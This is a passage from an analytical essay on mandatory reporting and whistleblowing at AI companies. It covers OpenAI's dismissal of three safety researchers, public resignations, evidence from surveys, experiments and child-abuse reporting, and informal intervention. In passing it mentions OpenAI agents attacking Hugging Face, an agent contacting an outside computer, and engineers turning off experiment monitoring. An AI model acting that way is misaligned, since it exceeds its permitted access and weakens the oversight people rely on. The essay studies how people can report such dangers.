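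OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three safety researchers it had dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News (2026), *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later, the researchers published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

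The researchers gave their own accounts in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X.

| Researcher | Reason the company gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
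| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason for his firing only verbally and without details, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

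### The leak inquiry

The Wall Street Journal later reported more about the investigation, in an account summarised by Free Press Journal. In September an article in The Information described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, it found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him.

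A leaker would use disappearing messages, but plenty of cautious people use them for harmless conversations. Disappearing messages also hurt an innocent employee, because she can no longer show what she wrote.

The three deny that they were The Information's source and say they do not know who was. They had been working on agreements between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for dangerous plans, and they say the article undermined this work. OpenAI could reasonably have suspected people who knew the subject well and cared about it, but it is also plausible that the three would not have leaked something that could undermine their own work.

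Several facts favour OpenAI's account. The inquiry seems to have started with a leak, not a safety complaint. Weeks earlier, according to Free Press Journal, a Saudi engineer at the company had been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. 394 of its employees had also signed the July petition for a slowdown, which makes it unlikely that the company dismissed these three simply for publicly holding the same opinion.

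The researchers' account also has support. Korbak's contact with METR was part of an investigation OpenAI had requested, and he and his colleagues say the company was still writing the rules for it during the work. Balesni says board members and senior executives knew about his discussions with other companies. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI encouraged them to work with outsiders and then punished them for how they did it.

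An employer might also find a real breach of its rules and punish it more harshly because the person responsible had become a nuisance. The most useful missing evidence is therefore how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If engineers with no interest in safety kept their jobs after sending similar messages to outsiders, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. Korbak and colleagues also mention rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, and say the company never put this allegation to them. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former staff, but as the three wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". That would be a problem even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for every dismissal, because its remaining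 staff don't know exactly what their colleagues were dismissed for.

Wang's account is the most troubling for anyone who wants people to report problems. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive almost immediately and asked IT again to remove her access. If OpenAI dismissed her mainly for that, others will learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes. But the company says each of the three broke its policies more than once, so it may have had other reasons to dismiss her.

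On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they set a deadline of November 13 and wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. These are the right questions, but OpenAI has no legal duty to answer a letter from individual members of Congress.

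The lawmakers also complained about OpenAI's August 31 reply to a letter Casar had sent after the Hugging Face attack. The reply did not mention the two employees who had warned executives months before. An internal report can easily stay hidden, because the people who receive it may be the only ones who know it exists, and they may not want to bring it up later.

None of the three researchers is known to have reported a colleague. If their account is accurate, OpenAI punished them for working with outsiders or for being outspoken. Their case is still relevant to researchers who want to report a colleague to someone outside the company. SB 53 does not protect reports to METR or Redwood Research, so a researcher who believed that an outside safety group like these would understand a danger better than the Attorney General's office would have to give up that protection to tell the group.

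### Resigning in public

Other critics have left before they could be dismissed. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI with an essay in The New York Times about the company's plans for advertising. She feared that a chatbot with a record of people's medical worries and relationship problems could manipulate them. The same week Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he led a research team on safeguards, and wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril". CNN noted that the letter referred only vaguely to the company and did not give his reason for leaving. Anthropic said it was grateful for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

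Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience when he announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Neither company immediately responded to Huamani, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

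Politicians noticed, and within days three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate were backing the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon was then due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, at the same hearing as representatives of large AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked AI whistleblowers to give evidence while the city considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

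David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public a few weeks after Coxon's. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company's habit of releasing products and then fixing what went wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. TechCrunch's coverage of the resignation did not report any connection with the three dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

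Resigning in public is very different from reporting a colleague. Coxon and Robinson criticised whole companies, and they addressed the public rather than someone with the power to investigate. They mostly gave a judgment about where the industry was heading. A regulator could investigate a claim that a particular engineer switched off the monitoring for a particular test, but not a claim that a culture is broken. Neither man's public statement would have satisfied a duty to report such an engineer.

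The risks also differ, because an employer cannot dismiss someone who has already left and publicity may protect a well-known critic, while a researcher who reports a teammate still has to work with the team. When someone resigns, the company also loses a person who understood the danger and could have reported the next one.

Counts of retaliation also miss researchers who resign because they expect their managers to punish them, since their resignations are recorded as ordinary departures.

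### How large is the risk?

Nearly all the public disputes come from OpenAI, but that does not show that other AI companies treat critics better. Their staff may have fewer complaints or be more afraid to voice them, and OpenAI gets a lot of press attention. Gantt cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. This suggests that the concern is widespread, but not how many of them reported anything or what happened to those who did.

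The researcher who saw an agent contact a computer outside the company can learn almost nothing from the public record about the risk of telling her manager, because none of the disputes involves a junior researcher who quietly told a manager about a teammate's experiment. She might reasonably guess that the risk is small. The record is more worrying if she goes outside the company. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all lost their jobs after disputes about what they had told outsiders. But nobody knows how many of their colleagues had similar conversations without trouble, so she can't estimate her own risk from these three cases.

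She could lose a lot by reporting. Suppose she holds equity worth as much as Kokotajlo's, $1.7 million, and would lose all of it if the company retaliated. Her expected loss is $17,000 if the chance of retaliation is 1%, and $340,000 if it is 20%. She has no evidence about which chance is closer to the truth, and neither figure includes her salary or the difficulty of finding another job in a small industry.

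When reporting is voluntary, a researcher who is unsure what will happen to her if she reports can decline to take the risk. A duty to report would force her to take it, even though neither she nor the people who wrote the rule could measure it. Her employer knows more than she does about how it has treated earlier reports, and it controls much of what will happen to her. It would be unfair for a company to punish her for staying silent while it kept that record secret.

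A duty to report might make a researcher who raises concerns somewhat safer, because an employer that has ordered its staff to report dangers cannot easily call a report disloyal. But OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of mishandling sensitive information, not of disloyalty to their colleagues or of raising concerns. A researcher who obeyed a duty to report could face the same accusation if she told the wrong person or disclosed too much.

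## Does making reporting compulsory produce more and better reports?

A duty to report makes researchers take risks they could otherwise avoid, so it should bring in useful warnings that whistleblower protection alone would miss. Surveys, laboratory games and the record of child protection suggest that requiring people to report often produces more reports. There is much less evidence that it produces better ones, and no AI company is known to have tested such a duty on its own staff.

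### Duties, fines and rewards compared

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, compared legal ways of getting employees to report illegal conduct. In experimental surveys, a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees imagined discovering that their employer was committing fraud. The facts of the fraud stayed the same, but the law varied. In different versions, it protected employees from retaliation, imposed a duty to report, fined them for staying silent, or offered a high or low reward. Participants predicted what they and other people would do.

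The "duty" in this experiment was an instruction with no penalty for ignoring it. The fine is closer to what doctors and lawyers face.

The law made little difference to participants who already felt strongly that they should report. Those who felt less strongly were most willing to report when they faced a fine or could earn a high reward. A duty alone therefore worked less well on this second group, whom a legislator would most want to influence.

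Tilton (2018), in *Women and Whistleblowing*, points out one exception. When the misconduct aroused little moral concern, women were more willing to report under a duty with no reward than for a low reward, while the reverse was true of men. Tilton suggests that a legal duty lets a woman present herself as a reluctant reporter, so nobody can accuse her of pride or greed. The difference might also come from rank, because women in companies are more likely to work below the person they would be reporting. If so, a duty might have more effect on junior AI researchers than on senior ones, but this is a guess.

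Feldman (2011) writes in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations* that participants also thought better of people who reported to avoid a fine than of people who reported for a reward. This partly supports the idea that compulsion makes a report seem less disloyal. But the comparison was with paid informants, so it doesn't show that people prefer a compulsory report to a voluntary, unpaid one.

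All these answers were predictions, and participants took a flattering view of themselves. They expected to report more often than their colleagues would, and expected their colleagues to report more often than most people. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and situational determinants*, note that people's stated willingness to blow the whistle seems only weakly related to whether they do it. They also consider the differences between the legal conditions too small and inconclusive to settle policy.

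### Fines in a laboratory game

Schmolke and Utikal therefore ran an experiment in which silence cost real money. They put 505 participants into groups of five and gave each person 100 points. One player could raise his own total to 120 by choosing a new distribution. This also gave a second player 120, cut a third to 60 and left the other two at 100. The computer then picked one of the players who knew about this choice. That player could pay six points to inform the fifth player, who knew nothing and could take points away from the wrongdoer.

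Some groups played with no further incentive. In others, the informed players earned 10 or 50 points for reporting, lost 10 or 50 points for staying silent, or were simply told that they were obliged to report. Rewards, fines and the instruction alone all increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. One likely reason is that people generally dislike losing money more than they like gaining it.

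This is better evidence than a survey, but conditions in the game favored fines much more than those in an AI company would. Every report was true, and a player who kept quiet was certain to be fined. A company often can't tell which of its researchers read a log and understood it, and Schmolke and Utikal warn that people may see a fine as an empty threat when the authority lacks that information. The fines were also small, since a point was worth five euro cents and the largest fine was €2.50. Only one player at a time could report, so the game didn't test what happens when several people know.

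A second experiment, with 364 participants, varied whether the player who could punish wrongdoing had gained or lost from it. Victims were more likely to report the wrongdoing when that player had also lost. AI researchers are seldom the victims of a colleague's experiment, so the result may not apply to them. But it suggests that people hesitate to report wrongdoing to someone who profits from it, and an AI company may profit from its researchers' dangerous work.

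Small fines can even increase the behavior they punish. Feldman describes a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which day care centers began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, perhaps because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. A researcher who lost a few hundred dollars of her bonus for staying silent might consider it a fair price for not betraying a friend. In later work with Doron Teichman, Feldman found that people were more likely to see a payment as a punishment if it was uncertain, came after the event or went to the government. A regulator's penalty would usually meet all three conditions, while a fixed deduction by an employer might not.

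### When every adult must report child abuse

Every US state requires certain professionals to report suspected child abuse, and some states extend the duty to all adults. Comparing these states with the others suggests what happens when a duty covers many more people, although most rules for doctors or lawyers set a much higher threshold than suspicion.

Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse*, used national data on 204,414 children reported as victims of physical abuse in 2013. States that required every adult to report had no higher rate of reports, or of confirmed reports, than other states. Members of the public made a larger share of the reports in those states, but each report was less likely to be confirmed. This difference was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for reports from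 professionals.

Some professionals also made fewer reports in states with a universal duty, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Perhaps a teacher feels less responsible when every neighbour has the same obligation. If so, extending a duty can replace well-informed reports with poorly informed ones. An AI company would run the same risk if it imposed a duty on all its staff, including people who know little about the experiments.

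Other data is less discouraging. In 2000, counties in states with a universal duty had higher rates of total and confirmed reports, even after adjusting for poverty and other differences, though the rate of confirmed reports was higher only for neglect. Child Trends, a research organisation, found no overall relationship in 2019 between a state's reporting rules and how likely investigators were to substantiate a report. In states with a universal duty, investigators were more likely to substantiate reports of physical abuse, sexual abuse and other harms than reports of neglect alone. Child Trends suggests that those harms may be easier to recognise.

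All these figures compare states that differ in many ways besides their reporting laws. Pennsylvania allows a comparison over time because it expanded its reporting duties after a major sexual abuse scandal. ProPublica counted the children involved in sexual abuse investigations in the five years before the change and the five years after.

| | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 29,766 | 42,366 |
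| Children whom investigators identified as likely victims | 10,410 | 10,399 |
| Share of investigated children identified as likely victims | 35% | 25% |

Pennsylvania investigated 12,600 more children and identified 11 fewer victims. These numbers seem to be strong evidence against the expansion, but they leave some room for doubt. If abuse became rarer during the decade, investigators may have been finding a larger share of victims even though the number they identified barely changed. The stricter law might also have frightened some abusers into stopping. Investigators can also miss real abuse, so an unsubstantiated report was not necessarily false.

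### Confiding in someone who must report

Many American universities require staff to report any account of sexual misconduct they hear from a student, whether or not the student agrees. Holland, Cortina and Freyd's *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault* (2018) examined the policies of 150 institutions and found that the great majority required most or all of their employees to report. It found little research showing that these policies help students, and argued that they can harm students by taking away their choice about whether to report.

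Compulsory reporting may lead a student who wants advice from a teacher, but not an investigation, to tell nobody. Much of the evidence for this comes from asking students how they would react, so it has the same weakness as Feldman and Lobel's survey. The concern is still plausible, and a similar one led Australia to change its law for doctors who treat other doctors.

AI researchers need to ask each other naive questions. A junior engineer who sees something odd in a log will probably first ask an experienced colleague whether it matters. If the colleague must formally report every worrying thing she hears, the engineer may decide not to ask. The company would then lose an easy way to separate real hazards from harmless oddities. A duty that applied only if the two of them still believed there was a danger after talking would do less damage.

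### Honour codes

Honour codes at American military academies also punish people who tolerate cheating. West Point's code reads, "A cadet will not lie, cheat, steal, or tolerate those who do," so a cadet who knows that a friend has cheated and says nothing has broken the code too. The threat of punishment has not always made cadets report cheating. In 1965 more than a hundred cadets left the US Air Force Academy, which has a similar code, over a cheating ring. Some of them had known about the cheating but had not taken part.

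Many civilian colleges have milder codes. In surveys from the early 1990s, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño found that students at colleges with honour codes admitted to less cheating than students elsewhere. It is hard to say how much the duty to report contributed, because these codes often came with a signed pledge, unsupervised exams and hearings run by students. Honest students may also have preferred colleges with a code.

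If reporting duties do discourage cheating, the number of reports is a poor measure of whether they work. A researcher may leave the monitoring on because he knows his teammates would have to report him for turning it off, and a count of reports would miss that success. The number of reports could even fall. Whoever administers the duty would need to measure the dangerous conduct itself, for example by checking at random how often monitoring is off when it should be on.

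### Why ten witnesses may be worse than two

People who all want a danger reported may each wait for someone else to report it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, a name the sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave it in 1985.

Suppose that n researchers know a colleague's experiment is dangerous. If at least one of them reports it, the company stops it, and each researcher gains a benefit b from avoiding the accident. Whoever reports suffers a loss c, such as a damaged friendship, which is smaller than b. A sole witness would therefore always report. With several witnesses, each would rather someone else did it.

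Now suppose that the researchers can't coordinate, and that each stays silent with the same probability, q. The chance that nobody reports follows in four steps:

1. A researcher who reports gets b − c for certain.
2. A researcher who stays silent gets b unless all the others stay silent too, which has a probability of q^(n−1). On average she gets b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
3. The two amounts must be equal. If reporting paid better, everyone would report, and then each person would gain by leaving it to the others. If silence paid better, nobody would report, and then each person would gain by speaking up. Setting b − c equal to b × (1 − q^(n−1)) gives q^(n−1) = c/b.
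4. Each researcher therefore stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n of them do so is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If reporting would harm a witness half as much as the accident would, c/b is 0.5. With two witnesses, the chance that nobody reports is 25%. With ten, it is 46%, because each witness reports only 7% of the time.

Suppose that everyone who stayed silent incurs a penalty p if nobody reported. This changes the second step. The average payoff from silence is then b × (1 − q^(n−1)) − p × q^(n−1), and by the same reasoning q^(n−1) = c/(b + p). If p equals b, q^(n−1) is 0.25.

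| Number of witnesses | Chance that nobody reports, no penalty | Chance that nobody reports, penalty equal to b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 42% | 18% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |

With ten witnesses, the penalty more than halves the chance that nobody reports, which is an argument for a duty. But the calculation assumes that the company always finds out who knew. If it has only a one-in-five chance of catching each silent witness, the expected penalty is a fifth as large, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 38%.

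Halving what a researcher loses by reporting (c) would work as well as the full penalty, since c/b would also be 0.25. It would also be better for researchers, who would lose less by reporting and face no punishment. A company that can make reporting much safer should therefore do so before it threatens to punish anyone.

Illinois's rule for lawyers applies even if someone else has already reported. If breaking such a rule always brought a penalty larger than c, everyone in this model would report. The danger would never go unreported, but the recipient would get ten reports of it.

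The model assumes that witnesses agree about the danger, know how many others have seen it, find reporting equally burdensome and feel no guilt about keeping quiet. It also assumes that one report is always enough. In practice, colleagues can ask each other who is going to tell the manager, and if the team has already chosen someone, the dilemma disappears.

According to Schmolke and Utikal, the evidence is mixed on whether extra witnesses discourage reporting. In the 2009 survey of American doctors, those in hospitals reported more often than those in small practices, even though hospitals usually have more witnesses. The model is best seen as a warning about teams where nobody is clearly responsible for speaking up.

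### The price of false alarms

In the volunteer's dilemma, every report is correct. In practice, a duty to report will also lead researchers to report harmless work, because those who are unsure can protect themselves by reporting. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a company has 500 projects, 5 of them dangerous. While reporting is voluntary, staff report 40% of the dangerous projects and 1% of the safe ones. The company then makes reporting compulsory, and these rates rise to 80% and 5%.

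| | Voluntary reporting | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous projects | 2 | 4 |
| Reports of safe projects | about 5 | about 25 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 29% | 14% |

The duty doubles the number of dangerous projects reported, but a report is half as likely to be right. The company finds two more dangerous projects and investigates about twenty more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous project does more than ten times as much harm as investigating a safe one.

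Many AI hazards pass that test easily. If a false alarm takes two days of an engineer's time, the company spends about forty days on twenty false alarms to find two dangerous projects. OpenAI would surely have spent that time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. But if every report stops a project for a month and puts a researcher under suspicion, the company loses twenty months of harmless work and upsets twenty innocent people. How the company handles reports therefore matters as much as how many it receives.

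The answer also depends on how common dangerous work is. If 50 of the 500 projects were dangerous, the same duty would uncover 20 more of them and add only 18 false alarms. An AI company rarely knows which situation it is in, because its staff disagree about what counts as dangerous.

If the safety team has too few staff, a duty to report can lead it to find fewer dangerous projects. Suppose the team can properly investigate only ten reports a year. Under voluntary reporting it receives about seven, investigates them all and finds both of the dangerous projects among them. Under the duty it receives about 29. If it can't tell in advance which are serious and picks ten at random, it will find an average of 1.4 dangerous projects, fewer than before, even though the number of useful warnings has doubled. In this example, the team would have to be able to investigate at least 15 reports a year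 before the duty helped it find more dangerous projects.

A safety team would not choose reports at random, and a good one would look first at those with logs attached. But bad reports can still keep a team from noticing good ones. In Pennsylvania, investigators took on thousands more cases without identifying more victims. This could be because nearly all the extra reports were false alarms, or because the extra work made investigators less thorough.

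Harsh punishment for the person accused can also make reports less useful. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) presents an economic model of a potential abuser and several potential victims. When the punishment is very large compared with what the abuser gains, the victims' decisions to report depend heavily on whether they expect others to report. Their reports can then reveal almost nothing about whether a crime took place, and crime becomes common. Pei and Strulovici propose lighter punishment as one remedy.

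In an AI lab, unlike in this model, a colleague who reports is usually a witness, and a single log may be enough to prove the case without a second accuser. The warning is still relevant when the evidence is one person's word against another's. If a company dismissed everyone whose work proved dangerous, its researchers might ask one another who else was willing to complain before deciding whether to report.

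### The most alarmed observer

A false alarm that would waste some time inside a company can do lasting damage in a newspaper. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) why such mistakes become more likely as more people are able to act alone. They consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can alone take a step that affects everybody. Each person judges independently whether the step would help, and each may be wrong. The decision therefore falls to whoever has the most favourable view of the step, even if everyone else thinks it would be a mistake.

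The researcher who exposes a colleague's experiment to the public will usually be the one most alarmed by it. Suppose twenty researchers read the log of a harmless project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must know. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes to the press is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Colleagues with similar training will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

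Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position talk to the others if they can, and otherwise give weight to the others' inaction. This is good advice for someone thinking of calling a journalist, but it is riskier for someone deciding whether to tell her manager, because the volunteer's dilemma gives her colleagues another reason to stay quiet. If nineteen people have read the same log and said nothing, they may all think the project is safe, or each may be waiting for someone else to report it.

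An internal report largely avoids the curse because it does not decide the outcome by itself. The manager can ask the other nineteen what they think and close the matter if the researcher was wrong, but nobody can take back a newspaper article. A confidential report to a regulator is more like an internal report, provided the regulator investigates before acting. The curse would return if a single report automatically stopped a project, since the most nervous member of each team could then halt its work.

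A duty to go public would make the problem worse, because it would require the most alarmed person to act on her own judgment rather than defer to calmer colleagues. De George sensibly guards against this by requiring evidence that would persuade an impartial outsider.

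## Can colleagues deal with dangerous work informally?

Many problems at work never need a report, because somebody talks to the person responsible. The researcher who saw an agent contact an outside computer could ask her colleague whether the computer's owner had agreed. She could also raise it at the team's next review meeting, or refuse to work on the run. If she objected to a whole line of research, she could sign a letter with other staff. Informal norms are a team's shared expectations that people will do such things when they see a danger. Someone who ignores them may lose her colleagues' respect but faces no official penalty.

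### A private word

A conversation can stop a dangerous experiment within minutes, or before it starts, whereas official investigations of research misconduct mostly begin after the event. *Responding to Research Wrongdoing* (2010), a guide for scientists by Keith-Spiegel, Sieber and Koocher, therefore recommends an informal approach when a colleague is only planning to do something wrong. In one of its cases, a scientist told a friend that he was going to alter his data a little, because he had worked too hard to risk an insignificant result. The friend told him to be truthful, and the scientist apologised for a "weak moment".

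Keith-Spiegel and her co-authors also favour informality for honest mistakes. An engineer who forgot to turn the monitoring back on will probably be grateful for a reminder, and a formal inquiry would waste everyone's time. Informality also appeals to people who think the official punishment is too harsh. Scientific American's *Faith in rehabilitation but not in official channels* describes mentors who fear that reporting a trainee's first offence would end the trainee's career. The US Office of Research Integrity rarely bars anyone from federal funding permanently, but losing it for even three years can derail a young scientist's career.

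The main weakness of a private warning is that it leaves no record. Suppose three colleagues, in different months, each tell the same engineer to switch his monitoring back on, and each thinks it is his first lapse. The guide recommends a formal report when there is a long-standing pattern, but nobody can see a pattern if every earlier warning was private. In another of its cases, several scientists knew a colleague was a cheat and confronted him themselves because their agency ignored such problems. He resigned a month later, and his next employer may never have learned why.

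A warning can also prompt someone who is deliberately breaking the rules to hide the evidence. And whoever gives the warning may wrongly assume that it worked, as Matthew Porteus did after he criticised He Jiankui's plan to edit human embryos. An AI researcher can at least check whether a colleague has stopped by looking at the log again the next day.

### How often scientists step in

Koocher and Keith-Spiegel (2010) reported in *Peers nip misconduct in the bud* that informal intervention can often prevent irresponsible science and is less risky than people fear. Their evidence came from an online survey of scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

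Koocher and Keith-Spiegel surveyed 2,599 scientists, and 84% knew of at least one incident of wrongdoing. Titus and her colleagues had found 9%, but they asked only about fraud and plagiarism in the previous three years. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel also asked about carelessness, incompetence and poor supervision, and set no time limit.

Of the scientists who knew of an incident, 63% tried to do something about it. Most of them acted informally, though some went to an official body. The most common reason for doing nothing was that the incident was not "their problem", which usually meant that they were only remotely involved or others were already dealing with it.

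Intervening achieved less than the article's title suggests. Only 28% of those who intervened resolved at least one of the incidents they described. Those who intervened rated the outcome as satisfactory or neutral in more than two thirds of incidents, so many of them were not unhappy with an attempt that had not fully solved the problem. They were about equally satisfied with informal and formal action.

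Half of those who intervened suffered no negative consequences, and a tenth said their standing at work had improved, but many suffered some harm. Still, few people regretted intervening. About a third would have done something differently. Of these, only a tenth would have stayed out of it, and most of the others wished they had acted sooner or more forcefully.

These figures probably make informal action look better than it is, because scientists who were proud of stepping in may have been more willing to answer than those who were ashamed of staying silent. The researchers also relied on each scientist's own account and did not hear from the people accused.

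The survey covered principal investigators, the scientists who run funded projects. Many of their stories involve students, assistants or technicians, whom they had the authority to correct. A professor who tells her assistant to redo an analysis is doing her job as a supervisor. Her success is weak evidence of what would happen if the assistant challenged her.

### What makes people speak up in teams

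Whether a junior researcher raises a concern may depend on how her team treats people who admit mistakes or ask awkward questions. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, came across this while investigating medication errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but investigators had detected more in them. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The most open units tended to have the highest rates of detected errors.

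Edmondson concluded that the open units were probably catching and admitting more of their errors, and that frightened staff elsewhere were hiding theirs. This is plausible, but eight units is a small sample, and a count of detected errors cannot show how many went undetected.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as asking for help or admitting a mistake. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did so tended to perform better. But the study used questionnaires and performance ratings, not counts of errors. Much of the later research also relies on what people say about their teams.

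Some of the best evidence on actual harm comes from US veterans' hospitals, which trained surgical teams to challenge one another about safety risks and to hold briefings guided by checklists. Neily and colleagues reported in the journal JAMA in 2010 that annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% in 34 that had not yet received it. The hospitals were not assigned at random, and the checklists may have saved more lives than the challenges did. Still, the result suggests that teams can learn to speak up and that this may prevent deaths.

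An AI company that counts the concerns its staff raise should not assume that a team that raises none is running safe experiments, because its members may be afraid of their manager.

Psychological safety also helps only if somebody on the team disagrees. The OpenAI staff who looked at the June alert before the Hugging Face attack judged that the test could continue. If everyone on a team shares that view, nobody will object, however free they feel to do so. The guide describes a laboratory so attached to one theory that some of its members ignored data that contradicted it. A junior scientist there tactfully proposed lunchtime seminars, but seminars might not change minds in time to stop an experiment that ends in nine days.

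### Refusing to take part

Bradford Perez, a medical student at Duke University, worked in the laboratory of Anil Potti, who claimed he could predict which drug would work for a particular cancer patient. Clinical trials based on this research began in 2007 and eventually enrolled more than 100 people with advanced cancer, according to The Cancer Letter's *Misconduct Expert Dissects Duke Scandal* (2015). The consent forms put the method's accuracy at about 80%, but the research was full of errors and manipulation.

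In 2008 Perez challenged his boss, left the laboratory early and took his name off four papers intended for prestigious journals. He also chose to repeat a year of his medical education. The Cancer Letter reports that Duke's administrators knew about his concerns, and other people's, that year. But Potti's senior collaborator, Joseph Nevins, seems to have examined the data only after it emerged that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar.

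Perez's refusal kept him from contributing to the fraud, which would satisfy Davis's theory of complicity, but it did not protect the patients. Refusal stops dangerous work only when the person refusing is hard to replace. A company that needed a particular engineer to run a test would have to listen to her, but it could give a junior researcher's task to someone else.

Keith-Spiegel and colleagues warn junior scientists to be very cautious about confronting someone senior and suggest giving the evidence to a more powerful person instead. One graduate student found that a professor's article was almost identical to an older one. The student told an adviser, who had the matter dealt with and never named the student. This worked because anyone could compare the two articles. A log from an AI experiment can be equally clear evidence, but the company's records may show who opened it.

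### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Staff who would not dare to object alone can do so together. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. Many more companies were involved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

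The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing development. By early August the list had grown to 1,324 names, according to Willison (2026). The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October count 394 signatories from that company, and credit one of them, Jasmine Wang, with coining "pacing" in this sense (Korbak and colleagues).

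The letter had support from leaders at the AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026). Some may have feared their employers, and others may just have disliked publicity.

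The open letter's wording made it easy to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, praises the drafters for requesting groundwork for a future slowdown rather than an immediate one, and for not spelling out the worst dangers. But to win such broad support, the signatories had to avoid criticising any particular project or asking any company to stop anything. A letter about one colleague's reckless experiment would have to be far more specific, and far fewer people would know enough to sign it.

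### What changed after the letter

In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to work together to "pace the frontier", in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On September 12, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours (Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On September 29, six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

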